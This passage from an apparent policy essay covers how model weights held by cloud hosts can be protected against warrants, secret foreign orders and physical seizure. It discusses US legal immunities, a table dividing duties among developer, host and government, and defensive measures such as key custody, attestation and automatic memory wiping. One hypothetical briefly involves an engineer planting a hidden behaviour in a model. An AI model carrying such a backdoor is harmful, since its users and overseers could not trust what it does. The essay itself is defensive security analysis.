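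Anthropic is also starting to build its own data centres. In October, Anthropic (2026) added the physical security of these data centres and the security of the underlying machines to its public goals, with a target date of July 2027 for most of the planned improvements. Running its own data centres would remove the outside host for some of its models, so an order for those weights would have to go to Anthropic, which would also take on the duties that hosts perform today.

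Progress on shutting out the remaining hosts is less clear. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that in February the company considered studying whether confidential computing could protect models throughout their development. It instead chose two other research projects, a small prototype of an isolated network and a method for checking that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. The method could reveal that someone had secretly altered or replaced a model, but it would not stop anyone from copying one.

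### Who bears the loss

A developer has little chance of compensation in the United States if its host hands over its model weights. Section 2703(e) of the Stored Communications Act (SCA) bars lawsuits against providers for supplying information "in accordance with the terms of" a warrant, court order or subpoena under the Act. Section 2707(e) gives anyone who relied in good faith on such an order a "complete defense", including against claims under other laws. A host that disclosed weights under a warrant would therefore probably be protected from a lawsuit by its customer even if a judge later found the warrant invalid.

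These protections cover a host only if it follows the order's terms, so one that delivered three models when the warrant named one might be liable for the other two. They also may not excuse the host from breaking a separate promise, such as a contractual duty to notify the developer. If no court had forbidden notice, the developer could sue over the host's failure to give it. But cloud contracts usually cap damages at a fraction of what a frontier model is worth.

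The immunity also comes from US law, and a German court would not have to apply it. If the host handed over the weights of the Berlin start-up from the earlier example under a US warrant, the start-up could try to sue the host in Germany for breach of contract or violation of trade secret law. That risk gives the host another reason to ask the US court for relief, though probably not enough reason to defy the court.

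Suing the US government is hardly more promising. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and the Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can be property. But courts have been reluctant to treat the seizure of evidence as a taking. In 2008 a federal appeals court rejected a compensation claim by AmeriSource, a drug wholesaler that nobody had accused of wrongdoing. Prosecutors had seized its medicines as evidence against a pharmacy and kept them until they expired.

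Compensation would not restore a developer's control of its model. The developer therefore has to do most of its work before an order arrives, using technical measures to limit what the host can read and a contract to specify how the host will respond.

### A division of duties

Each duty should go to whoever can actually perform it when an order arrives.

| Duty | Who should carry it | Why |
|---|---|---|
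| Choice of country | Developer | It knows best how much harm the loss of each model would do |
| Key custody | Developer | A host cannot hand over a key that it does not have |
| Attestation | Developer checks; host supplies suitable machines | A host that checked its own machines could approve an altered one |
| Legal challenge | Host, with the developer's help where the law allows | The host receives the order and may be the only one able to object |
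| Notice | Host; the government once the need for secrecy ends | The developer cannot find out any other way |
| Detection | Host records its staff's access; developer watches its keys and machines | Each sees only part of what happens |
| Response after disclosure | Government guards and deletes its copy; developer prepares for a leak | Only the holder of a copy can secure it |

To choose a country sensibly, the developer needs to know more than the data centre's address. The host should also disclose who owns the local operator, which governments can give that operator orders, and where the engineers who could copy the weights live. The EU's Data Act requires only part of this.

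Holding its own keys can harm a developer that manages them badly. If a ten-person start-up loses its key, it also loses its model, and if it keeps the key on a laptop, it may be easier to steal from than Amazon. Such a company is also much more likely to face theft than a warrant. Small developers should probably leave the keys in the host's key service until their weights are valuable enough to justify a security team. For a frontier developer, the benefits of holding the keys itself clearly outweigh the risks.

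Hosts will resist some of these duties because engineers need access to repair faults, and recording every use of that access costs money. But a host that cannot read its customers' weights also benefits, because it doesn't have to choose between obeying a court and protecting a customer.

The government's duties are the least developed. A warrant for a frontier model should specify where the agency will keep the copy, who may use it and when the agency must delete it. Section 2703 does not require any of this, but prosecutors could agree to it, and a judge might order it. Congress could require these terms and also require the agency to tell the developer if the copy leaks.

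### A US warrant to a US host

In a hypothetical first test, prosecutors suspect an engineer at an American developer of planting a hidden behaviour in a model for a foreign buyer. They do not know who at the company they can trust, so they serve a warrant and a nondisclosure order on the developer's American host, which stores the weights in Virginia.

If the host manages the encryption keys, it gives the government a readable model regardless of the developer's precautions against theft, and the developer may not find out for months. The host could ask the court to narrow the warrant, but it does not know the model well enough to suggest an alternative.

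If the developer holds the keys outside the host's systems, the host delivers an encrypted file. Prosecutors must then find someone at the developer who can decrypt it, perhaps the general counsel, and may ask a court to order that person to keep silent too. The developer will probably have to comply eventually, but it can first propose that investigators test the model on machines it has isolated for them, or agree with them on how they will store a copy.

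The division of duties works well here, mainly because of who holds the encryption keys. It leaves a gap if the same host also runs the model on ordinary servers, where the weights are readable in memory. An order for stored files would not cover weights in memory, but a broader order for technical help might.

### A secret order in a foreign data centre

In the second case, the developer runs a model in a country whose security agency can issue orders without a judge's approval. The host is an American company with a local subsidiary. Officers order two local engineers to copy the weights and threaten them with prison if they tell anybody, including head office.

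The host's promises to contest orders and give notice do not help, because the managers who made them do not know about the order. Even an honest host could assure the developer every month that nothing had happened. The developer has to rely on measures that work without the local staff's cooperation.

The developer can keep its keys in another country and release them only to machines that pass attestation. The host can also require a second approval for sensitive access, as Anthropic does for its own employees, from someone who lives abroad. The host's engineers could then truthfully say that they cannot copy the weights without that person's approval. Officers would then have to attack the hardware, as *TEE.fail* did.

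The developer might notice a machine that goes offline for unexplained repairs or requests the key at an odd time. It should investigate such signs as possible thefts, but it cannot count on seeing any. Choosing the country is therefore the developer's most important duty in this case, and it should keep its most capable models in other countries.

### Physical seizure abroad

In the third case, a government in a dispute with Washington sends soldiers into a data centre and takes control of the machines. The developer will easily detect this, because its servers will drop off the network or the seizure will be in the news, but the first few minutes matter most.

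A machine without power soon loses the weights in its memory, and its drives hold only encrypted files if the developer has kept the keys abroad. The danger comes from machines that are still running, because soldiers who keep the power on have readable weights in memory and time to bring in specialists.

The protection should be automatic, so that the host's employees don't have to disconnect machines at gunpoint. The software that runs the model could request permission from the developer's key service every hour and erase the weights from memory if it gets no reply. A long network failure would also interrupt the service, which seems acceptable in a country where the developer considers seizure possible. The developer should set this up as a routine security measure from the start, because wiping machines after officers arrive with a lawful warrant could be a crime in many countries.

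No company can hold off an army, so a government should be responsible for that part of the defence. American rules for nuclear power stations already make this distinction, requiring operators to defend their plants against saboteurs but not to design them to withstand an attack by an enemy of the United States. For a data centre abroad, the US government can threaten to stop chip exports, as it could in the Gulf, and negotiate for the return of the machines.

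Someone may have copied the weights even if the machines are returned. If any server stayed powered after the soldiers arrived, the developer should assume that the other government has a working copy. It should tell its own government what the model can do. If the model can find software flaws, the developer should also use it to look for them and warn the makers of the affected software before the other government exploits the flaws.
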